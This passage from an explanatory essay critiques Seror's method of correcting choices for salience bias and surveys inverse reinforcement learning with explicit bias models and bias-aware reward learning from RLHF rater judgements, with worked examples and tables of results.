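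### Risky choices in a Dutch panel

Seror first applied the method to the experiment in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), which gave 1,182 members of a Dutch survey panel 25 decisions each. For each decision, a computer drew a budget line at random and the participant divided points between two accounts along it. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be chosen, so an equal split carried no risk. Putting more into the cheaper account raised the expected payoff but added risk. Choi and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in consistency was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth, which is some reason to think that inconsistency reflects poor decisions and not just unusual tastes.

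Seror tried two defaults: the riskless split, and the point on the line where the computer placed the pointer at the start of the round. He estimated m separately for each person, then fitted a utility function to the corrected choices. From that function he computed r, a measure of risk aversion that combines the curvature of utility with an extra dislike of the worse outcome. The table shows his results when he chose m to maximise the Afriat index.

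| | Uncorrected | Riskless default | Pointer default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Afriat index | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Average r | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Median r | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Difference in r, women against men | +0.26 | +0.03 | +0.15 |
| Difference in r, over-65s against under-35s | +0.48 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Difference in r, high against low education | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.21 |

(The last three rows hold the other personal characteristics fixed.)

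With the riskless default, the average index after correction is above 0.99. Seror describes this as salience and inattention explaining more than 99% of violations, but the index measures how close choices are to consistency, not the share of violations removed. Before correction, people fell short of full consistency by 0.12 on average. The riskless default removes over 90% of that shortfall, and the pointer default removes a little under 60%.

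Seror also concludes that studies overestimate risk aversion when they leave biases in the data, and that women and older people look more risk averse largely because they are more biased. The first conclusion depends on the choice of default, since average r hardly changes when the pointer is the default. The links with gender and age weaken under both defaults. The link with education mostly doesn't weaken, although Seror describes it as much weaker too. The gap between people with medium and low education shrinks with the riskless default, but the gap between high and low education widens slightly.

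A more basic problem with the fall in risk aversion is that the correction should make most participants look more risk averse. About three quarters of them had an m above 1, so the correction moved their choices towards the riskless split. Suppose points in one account cost 1 and in the other 2, and someone with a budget of 9 takes 6 of the cheap points and 1.5 of the expensive ones. If her utility for money is x^(1−ρ)/(1 − ρ), with no extra dislike of the worse outcome, the ratio of the two amounts equals 2^(1/ρ). The ratio is 4, so ρ is 0.5. Correcting with m = 2 gives 4.5 and 2.25. The ratio is now 2, so ρ, her risk aversion, doubles to 1.

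Seror argues that women and older participants stay near the riskless option because they keep it in mind, not because they dislike risk. In his formula, that behaviour would mean an m below 1. Yet his estimates of m are higher for women than for men, and higher for people aged 50 to 64 than for those under 35. The reported results on risk aversion are hard to reconcile with his method, and they need to be recalculated before anyone relies on them.

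Differences in carelessness could also explain part of the pattern. In the 2011 version of their paper, Choi and colleagues reported that men were more consistent than women and younger people more consistent than older ones. A correction can improve consistency more for someone with more violations, so less consistent groups will tend to get larger estimated biases whatever caused their violations. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, list measurement error, information the analyst can't see and misperception as possible causes of departures from rational choice. Only misperception is a bias in Seror's sense, but his search for m has no separate term for the other two.

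The same problem affects his choice between the two defaults. He favours the riskless one partly because its estimates of m are more closely related to age, education and other characteristics. But if consistency varies with those characteristics, estimates that only reflected inconsistency would show the same relationship.

### Grocery purchases

The second application uses two years of scanner data on 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a city in the American Midwest. Echenique and colleagues had already applied their money-pump index to these households and found many violations, most of them small. Once they allowed for error in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. The average Afriat index was 0.97, so there was little inconsistency for a correction to explain.

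No basket was on display here, so Seror used the household's memory of its past purchases as the default. Recent purchases and those made at similar prices count for more in this memory. Besides m, the model then has two parameters, one for how quickly memory fades and one for how much price similarity matters. When all three parameters could vary, the average index rose to nearly 1. The average m was about 2.6, which again suggests salience thinking.

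The estimates gave so much weight to price similarity that Seror wondered whether shoppers compare their purchases with zero. But a default of zero, with the same m for every good, can't make choices more consistent. The correction then divides every quantity by the same number, which reduces the cost of every bundle by the same proportion at each week's prices and leaves every violation in place. Any gain in consistency has to come from whatever remains of the remembered purchases.

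He also estimated left-digit bias, the tendency to read $4.99 as closer to $4 than it is. The model assumes that a shopper perceives a price p as θ·p + (1 − θ)·(p rounded down to whole dollars), and the analyst picks the θ that makes her purchases most consistent. The average θ was 0.83, at which $4.99 is perceived as about $4.82. Avner Strulov-Shlain had found an average of 0.78 with a different method and different data. This independent comparison is the paper's best evidence that maximising consistency can recover a real bias. Left-digit bias alone did not remove all the violations, so the method doesn't succeed with every bias an analyst might propose.

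### The check against random choosers

One objection is that if an analyst searches for whatever transformation raises the consistency score most, the score will go up even when no bias is present. Seror's reply relies on a test that Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987. A computer picks a random point on each of a person's budget lines, checks whether these choices violate GARP, and repeats the process many times. The Bronars score is the share of repetitions in which the random choices violate GARP. A high score means that the budget lines cross often enough for careless choices to show up as violations.

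For the shopper with $9, the score is 1/9. A violation requires each week's purchase to cost less than $9 at the other week's prices, and a random purchase has a 1/3 chance of doing so. The 25 budgets in the Dutch experiment are a far more demanding test, with a score that rounds to 1.00. Seror found the same score after correction, and took this as a sign that the gain in consistency did not come from making violations harder to commit.

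But the score could not have changed in that experiment. Both defaults lie on the budget line, so a corrected choice costs as much as the original, and prices and budgets stay the same. Bronars' test uses only those prices and budgets, so it would give the same result for any m, even a badly chosen one.

The test also leaves out the search for m, which is the subject of the objection. With the riskless default, raising m moves every choice towards an equal split, and someone who always splits her budget equally never violates GARP. A large enough m therefore brings any set of choices, including random clicks, as close to full consistency as the analyst likes.

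The shopper's two purchases show how strong this effect is. A default of 3 kilos of each food, which costs $9 in both weeks, can replace the app's basket. With m = 10, her corrected purchases are then 2.8 and 3.1 kilos in the first week and 3.1 and 2.8 in the second, and her Afriat index rises from 0.67 to 0.97. With this correction, *any* pair of purchases that used up her budgets would score at least 0.95, whereas uncorrected pairs can score as low as 0.5.

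Many of the Dutch participants received corrections of this size. The median m was 2.28, which moves a choice 56% of the way to the riskless split, and a quarter of the participants had an m above 6.66, which moves it at least 85% of the way. Some of these participants may really have exaggerated the contrast with the safe option, but careless participants would also have got a large m and a corrected score near 1.

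Bronars' test matters more for the scanner data, because a remembered basket need not lie on the current budget line and the correction can change how the budgets cross. The correction lowered the average score only from 0.22 to 0.20 or 0.21, depending on the index. But a score of 0.22 means that about four in five random shoppers would pass the consistency test without any correction, so near-perfect consistency is easy to achieve in these data.

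A better check would repeat the whole procedure on random choosers, giving each the m that makes her look most consistent, and compare their gains with those of real people. Seror's paper doesn't report such a check. Statisticians already have suitable tools. In *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?*, for example, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a consumer behaves randomly, and accept that she approximately maximises utility only if her purchases give enough evidence against that hypothesis. As of June 2026, Seror's web page still listed the 2024 paper as a working paper, and no revision or published reply seems to have appeared.

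Seror has since used a check of this kind on a different index. *How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) measures how far a few simple rules, such as "take the option with the better worst outcome", can account for a person's choices between gambles. Like the 2024 method, it searches for the interpretation that gives the highest score. In the largest data set, with 686 people, the average score was 0.545, but two rules, one that always picks the left option and one that always picks the right, guaranteed about 0.52 by themselves.

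He therefore fitted standard models of noisy choice to each person, used the models to simulate choices, and recomputed the maximum score for the simulated data. About 62% of people scored significantly higher than a fitted version of prospect theory could explain, and 53% scored significantly higher than the best available predictive model could explain. The same comparison for m would show how much of the rise from 0.88 to nearly 1 would also occur for a purely careless chooser.

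## Inverse reinforcement learning with an explicit model of bias

Seror estimates a bias by how consistent a person's choices become when he corrects for it, and his method does not account separately for carelessness. Researchers who model bias in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimate it by how probable it makes the person's behaviour, and their choice models already include a term for random error. They model specific ways in which people plan badly, whereas ordinary IRL assumes that people choose rationally or with only random error. In the most ambitious work, they infer a person's rewards, her beliefs and the strength of her biases together.

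The approach is most useful when the observer can follow someone over time. An observer who only sees a woman eating a doughnut can't tell whether she likes doughnuts best or gave in to temptation. He can work out much more if he also knows that she had set out for somewhere else.

### A plan and a lapse

Suppose the woman sets out for a salad bar five minutes away. Her route passes a doughnut shop after three minutes, and she goes in when she reaches the door. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so she divides a reward's value by 1 plus the delay in minutes. Let S be the value of the salad to her and D the value of the doughnut.

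At the start, the salad is worth S/6 and the doughnut D/4. She heads for the salad, so S/6 is greater than D/4, which means S is more than 1.5 times D. At the door, the delays are 0 for the doughnut and 2 for the salad, so she compares D with S/3. She goes in, so S is less than 3 times D.

The plan and the lapse together imply that she values the salad between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the doughnut. A model that assumes her final choice reflects her preferences ranks the doughnut higher.

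The observer may not know k. For any positive k, S/D lies between (1 + 5k)/(1 + 3k) and 1 + 2k, which is 1.4 to 2 for k = 0.5 and about 1.6 to 5 for k = 2. The lower limit is always above 1, so she values the salad more however steeply she discounts, but how much more depends heavily on k.

The calculation also assumes that she was heading for the salad. The doughnut shop is on the way to the salad bar, so her first three minutes would look the same if she had wanted a doughnut all along. A second branch of the shop, two minutes away in the opposite direction, would help to settle this, because anyone who knew about it and simply wanted a doughnut would have gone there. If she knew about it and still walked towards the salad bar, that would show that S/6 is greater than D/3, which would narrow the range to between 2 and 3.

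Some people anticipate their lapses. Suppose there is no second branch, but a longer route to the salad bar takes seven minutes and avoids the shop. If S is less than 3D, a woman who can predict her own choices expects to end up with a doughnut on the short route. At the start, she is therefore choosing between a doughnut in three minutes, worth D/4, and a salad in seven, worth S/8. She takes the detour if S is more than 2D. If S were more than 3D, she could walk past the shop without giving in and would have no reason to take the longer route. The detour therefore also implies a ratio of S to D between 2 and 3, even though she never eats a doughnut.

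### Inferring the whole planner

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. It uses a generative model, a program that simulates how someone with given values, beliefs and biases would act, and applies Bayes' rule to infer those values, beliefs and biases from the person's actions. The simulated people walk around a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. The model has five parts.

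1. The walker chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β·EU), where EU is the expected utility of the action as she sees it. This is the Boltzmann formula, so she sometimes slips.

2. She discounts hyperbolically. For an action a in state s, at a delay of d steps from now,

 EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + k·d) + the average of EU(a′; s′, d + 1),

 where s′ is the next state and a′ is what she expects to do there.

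3. Her forecast of a′ depends on her type. A *naive* planner expects her later self to weigh the options as she does now, so she works out a′ with the delay set to d + 1. A *sophisticated* planner knows that everything will look closer by then and works out a′ with the delay set to 0. When either of them acts, she uses d = 0, so only the sophisticated planner predicts her own behaviour correctly.

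4. She may be wrong about the world. Her beliefs are a probability distribution over states, such as a 90% chance that the noodle shop is open. She updates them by Bayes' rule when she sees something new, and averages expected utility over them.

5. Her utilities, beliefs, discount rate k, noise parameter β and type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated) together make up one possible person, θ. The observer's posterior is

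 P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ).

Evans and colleagues gave every component an independent, uniform prior over a limited range. They divided the continuous components into a grid and calculated the posterior exactly. Each restaurant had one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut could be delicious at first and disappointing soon after.

The noise term lets the observer compare explanations by how probable they make the behaviour. Suppose the woman in the earlier example discounts naively, with k = 1 and β = 1, and the salad is worth 20 to her and the doughnut 10. If we ignore noise in her forecast, she sets out for the salad with probability about 0.70 and goes into the doughnut shop with probability about 0.97, so the probability of both is about 0.67. Someone who makes random errors but does not discount chooses the salad with the same probability p both times,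 so the probability of planning to have the salad and then choosing the doughnut is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. After three such trips, naive discounting makes the behaviour about twenty times as probable as noise alone does.

That figure overstates the support for the naive explanation, because it assumes values that suit that explanation. A Bayesian observer has to average over all the values the person might have had, and naive discounting explains the trip only if the salad is better than the doughnut by the right amount.

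In one of the grid walks that Evans and colleagues worked through, the walker skips the nearer branch of a doughnut chain, heads for the café and goes into the chain's other branch on the way. If she knows the area and the two branches are identical, the posterior favours either a very noisy chooser or a naive planner who values the café somewhat more than the doughnuts.

In another walk, she takes a longer route to the café, past a noodle shop that turns out to be closed. A sophisticated planner would take this route to avoid the doughnuts, but someone who wanted noodles and thought the shop was open would take it too. Both explanations remain possible in the posterior, but noodles have a high utility only where she also strongly believed the shop was open, so the observer has to infer her values and beliefs together.

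The contrast with the standard method was clearest for a sequence of three walks in which the walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. When time inconsistency was left out, the model implied that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

### How people interpret the same walks

The walkers are fictional, so they have no true preferences to check these inferences against. Evans and colleagues instead compared the inferences with people's judgements, reasoning that people are good at working out what others want in familiar situations.

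In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the lapse or the detour and rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. But they had already seen two walks that suggested the walker preferred the café, so the experiment mainly shows that people think of temptation once they have evidence about what someone wants.

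In the second experiment, the researchers gave participants no such background and did not tell them that the walker knew the area. The participants wrote their own explanations, 31 for the lapse and 40 for the detour. The model's three most plausible types of explanation matched the participants'. False beliefs (such as not knowing about the nearer branch) and ordinary preferences (such as liking the second branch better) scored higher than time inconsistency, so a single odd walk is weak evidence of bias.

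The third experiment showed 50 people the three walks in which the walker ate doughnuts twice, and 54% of the people thought she preferred the café. The paper compares this with the model's 59%, although the first figure is a share of people and the second is a degree of belief. The paper gives the 54% a 95% margin of error of 7 points, but the usual margin would be about 14 points if each person gave one answer. An even split is within either margin. The result still counts against the simple rule that people value most what they choose most often, because under that rule nearly everyone should have said doughnuts.

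None of the experiments tested whether the inferences were correct about any real person. Evans and colleagues acknowledged this gap and listed alternatives to human judgement as a priority for further work.

### Two systems and one doughnut

Hyperbolic discounting is only one way to explain a lapse. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) uses the dual-system model from psychology, in which a fast, automatic system 1 suggests an action and a slow, deliberate system 2 can overrule it, with a penalty of ψ times the reward that system 1 loses. Each system has its own reward function and discount factor.

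In his example, a dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. The doughnut gives system 1 a reward of 1 and system 2 a reward of −1, while the kale gives them 0 and 1. When she chooses a snack to eat now, the doughnut is worth −1 to system 2 and the kale 1 − ψ, so she takes the kale if ψ is below 2. When she chooses for tomorrow, each system discounts its own rewards, and she takes the kale if ψ is below 2·δ₂/δ₁, which is 3.3 with the discount factors from his simulations (0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2). Someone with a ψ between 2 and 3.3 will therefore eat a doughnut today and order kale for tomorrow, like many of the office workers in Amsterdam.

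Peysakhovich then simulated dieters on a grid, with ψ at 5. Those who started close to the doughnut ate it, while others walked around it to reach the kale. He generated 50 noisy walks from each starting square and gave every inference method the true discount factors. Standard IRL inferred that the dieters liked doughnuts, because a rational planner would have no other reason to eat one. A designer who relied on this would offer them a doughnut rather than nothing, which would make them worse off by system 2's rewards. IRL with the correct dual-system model inferred that only system 1 valued the doughnut.

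An almost correct model was less reliable. Peysakhovich simulated some dieters whose system 1 anticipates that system 2 will intervene later, and others whose system 1 does not. A model that assumed anticipation still ranked the snacks correctly for dieters without it. But a model that assumed no anticipation produced the same wrong conclusion as standard IRL when applied to dieters with it.

The dual-system model and hyperbolic discounting can both imply that someone prefers the healthy option but differ in what they imply about her welfare. In the salad example, the doughnut has a positive value, so it is better for the woman than going without lunch. For Peysakhovich's dieter, a doughnut is worse than nothing. Peysakhovich considers it an advantage that his model gives a clear welfare ranking, provided that system 2's utility is the person's true utility. Under that assumption, the pleasure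 of eating a doughnut counts toward a person's welfare only if system 2's reward function includes it, and IRL can't establish that it should.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Time inconsistency is one departure among many. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared a wide range of them by starting from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a rational planner:

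V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + δ·V(s′)].

The value of being in state s, V(s), is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states the best action might lead to. A planner can calculate V by starting with a guess and applying the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues modelled each bias by altering one part of the equation.

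| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Make better actions more likely, by the Boltzmann formula | Random error |
| The probabilities P | Raise each to the power n and rescale, with n above 1 | Illusion of control |
| The probabilities P | Multiply each by exp(ω × the value of the outcome) and rescale | Optimism (ω above 0) or pessimism (ω below 0) |
| The reward r | Use log(1 + r) for gains and −c·log(1 + \|r\|) for losses | Loss aversion, and weak response to large amounts |
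| The sum of present and future | Take the larger of the present reward and a mix of present and future | Attention to the peak of an experience |
| The discount factor δ | Lower it, look only h steps ahead, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

They tested the effect of these biases using simulated people, because no one knows a real person's true reward function to check the inferences against. In the main test they used 20 small, random decision problems with 64 candidate reward functions each. They scored each inference by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the posterior gives to the true reward function.

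An observer that knew the exact bias could often learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. With 30 steps of behaviour, this was true at one or more strengths of every type of bias except the one based on prospect theory.

A choice between two snacks shows how this is possible. A rational woman takes the apple every time, whether she prefers it slightly or strongly. Suppose instead that two women are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and that the apple's reward exceeds the other snack's by 0.2 for one woman and by 3 for the other. The first takes the apple 55% of the time and the second 95%, so how often each makes a mistake shows how strong her preference is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases rational behaviour reveals nothing about which reward function is correct, while the choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational person reveal it completely. An observer would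 need unlimited data to know those probabilities exactly.

In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and the observer tried to infer which of four reward functions the driver had, with no initial reason to favor any of them. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 from guessing blindly. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. This reduced the log loss to 0.690, roughly what the observer would get by narrowing the four candidates to two.

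These results show what a perfectly informed observer could learn. They don't show that bias generally helps inference, because many strengths of bias made it harder, and the comparison uses the best setting for each type of bias.

The second finding is more worrying for ordinary IRL. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer who assumed that every biased person was merely noisy. This assumption harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did. In some cases the observer's log loss was worse than if he had ignored the behaviour and kept his prior.

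In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because she looks only a few steps ahead and a larger one is farther away than that. The observer assumes that she weighed both, and concludes that the small reward is worth at least nearly as much to her as the large one. More data of the same kind would make him more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

An observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one who assumed noise. The same was true of an observer who mistook a low discount factor for a short horizon, or the reverse. This is encouraging, but Peysakhovich's two versions of system 1 also look similar, and confusing them could reverse the result. We need error bounds, rather than a few simulations, to tell how wrong a model can be before the inference fails. Researchers have also tried to learn the bias from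 behaviour instead of assuming it, though Chan and colleagues describe the benefit in an early attempt as very limited.

### Attention and foresight since 2025

Studies before 2025 showed that the approach could work in small, artificial settings. Later studies used more realistic tasks, and one used records of real behaviour, but none has yet shown that the method recovers what real people value.

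*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who notice only some of what is on the road. A driver chooses which objects to keep in mind by weighing how much each improves her plan against the effort of tracking it. Habit also affects this choice, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to ignore ice. The driver then plans perfectly for the simplified scene she has in mind.

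Banerjee and colleagues assumed that they knew the rewards and inferred only the habits. They simulated 1,000 drivers, with 125 drives each, and recovered the habits concerning ice and traffic cones well, but had more trouble with those concerning parked cars. Hitting a parked car cost 100 points and ended the drive, so drivers paid attention to parked cars whatever their habits, which made the habits hard to infer from their behaviour.

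They also tested whether standard IRL could explain inattention as an unusual taste. They gave it 100 drives by a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice, and let it add a bonus for driving over ice. The simulated driver crossed two ice patches about equally often. The best-fitting rational driver was more erratic, mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes failed to reach her destination. An observer could tell from this poor fit that his choice model was wrong, but not from the woman's final choice of a doughnut, which a liking for doughnuts explains perfectly.

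Banerjee and colleagues then used road layouts and traffic recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. They recovered the habits of 215 drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. But the drivers were still simulated, and the researchers left two harder tasks for later: inferring rewards and attention together, and testing the method on people.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used data from people playing two computer games. In one, 52 people controlled a pedestrian crossing roads, with 30 seconds for each attempt. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. The researchers assumed that each person has one reward function but looks further ahead in some situations than in others.

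For each participant, they trained several planners on the same inferred reward. In the pedestrian game, the planners added up rewards over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and used a learned estimate for later rewards. A separate network, the router, then learned how much weight to give each planner in each situation. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a participant's next action in attempts held back from training.

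| Method | Pedestrian game | Highway game |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several depths, with fixed weights in each attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several depths, with weights that vary by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The full method improved on standard IRL by about 10 percentage points in the pedestrian game and 9 in the highway game. Varying the depth by situation accounted for about 3 and 4 of those points, respectively. Part of the gain may come from training the router directly on participants' actions, unlike the planners in standard IRL. Direct imitation still predicted best, and in the highway game a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did equally well.

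The inferred rewards matter more here than the predictions, and they barely changed. Rewards from the new method had an average correlation with those from standard IRL of about 0.75 in the pedestrian game and 0.86 in the highway game. Repeating the new method with a different random seed gave correlations of about 0.80 and 0.87. The more realistic choice model therefore improved the predictions without much changing the conclusions about what people valued. Limited foresight may do little harm to reward inference in these games, or the method may not be sensitive enough to detect the difference.

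In all ten types of situation that Kim and colleagues examined in the pedestrian game, the inferred reward favoured stepping forward over waiting, although participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them. Training also included the game's own rewards for finishing and penalties for collisions, so the planners did not have to learn these goals entirely from the participants. Kim and colleagues do not treat the inferred reward as a true reward that the data could identify.

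Kim and colleagues checked the inferred foresight against questionnaires. More anxious pedestrians varied their planning depth less, but the correlation weakened from −0.30 to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for game scores. In the highway game, more impulsive people increased their planning depth more when close to another car (a correlation of 0.42 after the same control), but this measure of depth reproduced poorly between training runs. The evidence that the model measures real foresight is thin, and Kim and colleagues suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure.

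### How IRL compares with correction

Correction and IRL with an explicit model of bias both start with a choice model in which behaviour depends on values and biases, invert the model to infer the values, and leave the biases out of any advice.

IRL and correction toward consistency can give the same answer if they use the same data and the same choice model. The woman with back pain from the earlier example would accept a 15% risk of death for a cure, but no more. At that risk, she is as likely to accept the treatment as to refuse it, so the Boltzmann formula gives the two options equal value whatever β is. If the choice model is prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, IRL gives living with back pain a utility of 0.57, as the correction does. In practice, the two approaches differ in the ways listed here.

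| | Correction | IRL with an explicit bias |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Answers to designed questions, or purchases at known prices | Sequences of actions, often in ordinary activities |
| Beliefs | The analyst states the odds or knows the prices | The observer assumes them or infers them with the rewards |
| Bias parameters | Published averages, separate questions, or the values that make choices most consistent | The values that make the behaviour most probable, combined with any prior |
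| Random error | Usually no separate term | Part of the choice model |
| Result | Usually one set of utilities | One reward function, or a distribution over many |
| Normative standard | Stated in advance, as expected utility or GARP | Enters when someone optimises the inferred reward |

The source of the bias parameters matters most when data are scarce. Lipman and colleagues measured each student's loss aversion with separate questions, so they did not have to infer it from the same answers as the utilities. Evans and colleagues had to infer both the discount rate and the utilities from the same few walks, and a high value for the café with steep discounting explains a detour about as well as a lower value with milder discounting. More behaviour might separate the two explanations. Seror's method, like IRL, estimates the bias from the choices themselves, but its criterion, consistency,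 is normative.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker say openly that they want people to follow expected utility, so a critic knows what to dispute. In IRL, the designer makes the corresponding decision after the inference, when giving the reward function to a system that maximises it, so the decision is easy to miss. Suppose the salad is worth twice as much as the doughnut to the woman at the shop door. An assistant that ignores delay (δ = 1) would send her on to the salad bar. One that discounts exponentially, with δ = 0.7 per minute, would value the salad at 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 doughnuts and tell her to go in. It would have given the same advice at the start of her walk, so its recommendations are consistent over time. Both assistants use the same inferred values, and their advice differs only because the designer chose a different δ.

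## Biased judgements in the training of language models

Developers of chatbots also infer rewards from choices, in this case judgements about text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers with high scores. Fitting the reward model is the same kind of inference as working out how much someone values a snack from how often they pick it.

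With two options, the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(A over B) = σ(β·[r(A) − r(B)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) derives the formula as economists do, by adding a random term to each option's value. Developers usually use the same β for every rater and comparison. If 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A gets the higher score, and the other 25% count as noise under the formula.

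Combining judgements from many raters works badly when most of them make the same mistake. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the example of Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. Psychologists asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If raters judge a chatbot's answers in the same way, the reward model gives the wrong answer the higher score, and adding raters makes that score more precise without correcting it.

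### Errors that do not average out

Some inconsistency among raters looks like noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who gave the same routine chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100 on three occasions. Errors like these would cancel out over enough ratings.

Some rating errors may not cancel out across raters. In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering out such raters produces better reward models.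 *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related concern that working conditions could push many raters' judgements in the same direction even if the raters never influence one another.

Raters may also make many of their choices with little conviction. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare chatbot answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details of the rejected answer. These results don't show that the original choices were wrong.

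Wu then trained reward models on data in which some of the labels (records of which answer the rater preferred) were reversed. Reversing 30% of labels did little damage if they came from the pairs with the clearest difference in quality, but nearly destroyed the signal if they came from the closest pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which gives less weight to suspect labels, concludes that no method can undo reversals on close pairs.

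### Trusting some judgements less

Horter and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but let β vary with each comparison. They ask a second language model, the judge, how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. If the judge's estimate is D, then

β = σ(k·(θ − D)),

where θ sets the level of suspicion at which β is one half and k sets how sharply it falls. In their main test, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. An estimate of 0.3 therefore gives a β of about 0.95, and an estimate of 0.5 gives about 0.05.

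The researchers tested this on about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. For each case, they paired the least biased option with the most biased one. They simulated human raters by marking the biased option as preferred in a fixed share of labels, then trained a reward model and a language model on the result. Before this training, the language model chose the less biased option 42.4% of the time.

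| Share of labels favouring the biased option | Less biased answers after training, β fixed at 1 | Less biased answers after training, β varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These are large gains, but a lower β can't turn a wrong judgement into a right one. Let d be the score of the answer the rater chose minus the score of the one she rejected. Training minimises the loss −log σ(β·d), and the slope of this loss is

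−β·σ(−β·d).

For any positive β the slope is negative, so training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The comparison has less effect as β approaches 0, and none at 0.

The method worked in this test because some of the labels were right. Suppose three labels favour the biased option and one favours the correct option. When the two options start with equal scores, the three labels favour the biased one with a combined strength of 3 times their β, while the single label favours the correct one with a strength equal to its own β. Considered by itself, this case gives the correct option the higher score only if the single label's β is more than three times as large as the others'. With values of 0.95 and 0.05, it is about 20 times as large. If all four labels had favoured the biased option, that option would have kept the higher score at any positive β.

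It also follows that β has to depend on which answer the rater chose. If β depends only on the question, all four labels get the same value and the majority wins. Horter and colleagues tried this on a smaller set of 205 questions, and the trained model was right only 9.4% of the time, about the same as with β fixed. When β depended on the chosen answer, the figure was 54.6%. (The test portion had only 21 questions, so the exact numbers mean little.)

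Strictly speaking, this turns the formula from a model of choice into a way of weighting evidence. Suppose the better answer's score is higher by 2. If β is 0.95 when the rater chooses that answer and 0.05 when the rater chooses the other, the formula gives the two choices probabilities of about 0.87 and 0.48. These add up to more than 1, so they can't describe how any rater chooses.

The correction is meant to match an answer key. In the smaller dataset, the key contains correct answers to problems about probability and similar matters, and in the larger one, the options that a published measure scores as least biased. Horter and colleagues used the key to choose k and θ. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases that the judge tended to score the wrong way round, and reversed its scores for those. Accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed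 β for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most 1 point higher for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time.

The Linda problem has a correct answer, but many comparisons in RLHF concern tone, tact or how much detail to give, where there is no answer key that a judge could learn to apply. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people said, but reply that they only discount choices where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational.

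*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) replaces β with a separate trust value for each rater, which can be negative. If a rater consistently prefers the worse option, a negative value reverses her choices, so the method can still learn from them. But changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices the same, so the labels alone aren't enough to tell which raters are reversed. The paper resolves this by assuming that reliable raters outnumber reversed ones. In simulations that met this condition, the method found the correct signs about 99% of the time. The assumption fails when most people share a bias, as in the Linda problem.

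### Differences that raters miss

A rater may choose badly because she didn't notice what mattered. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds of choosing one answer over another as

log-odds = η + β·Δ.

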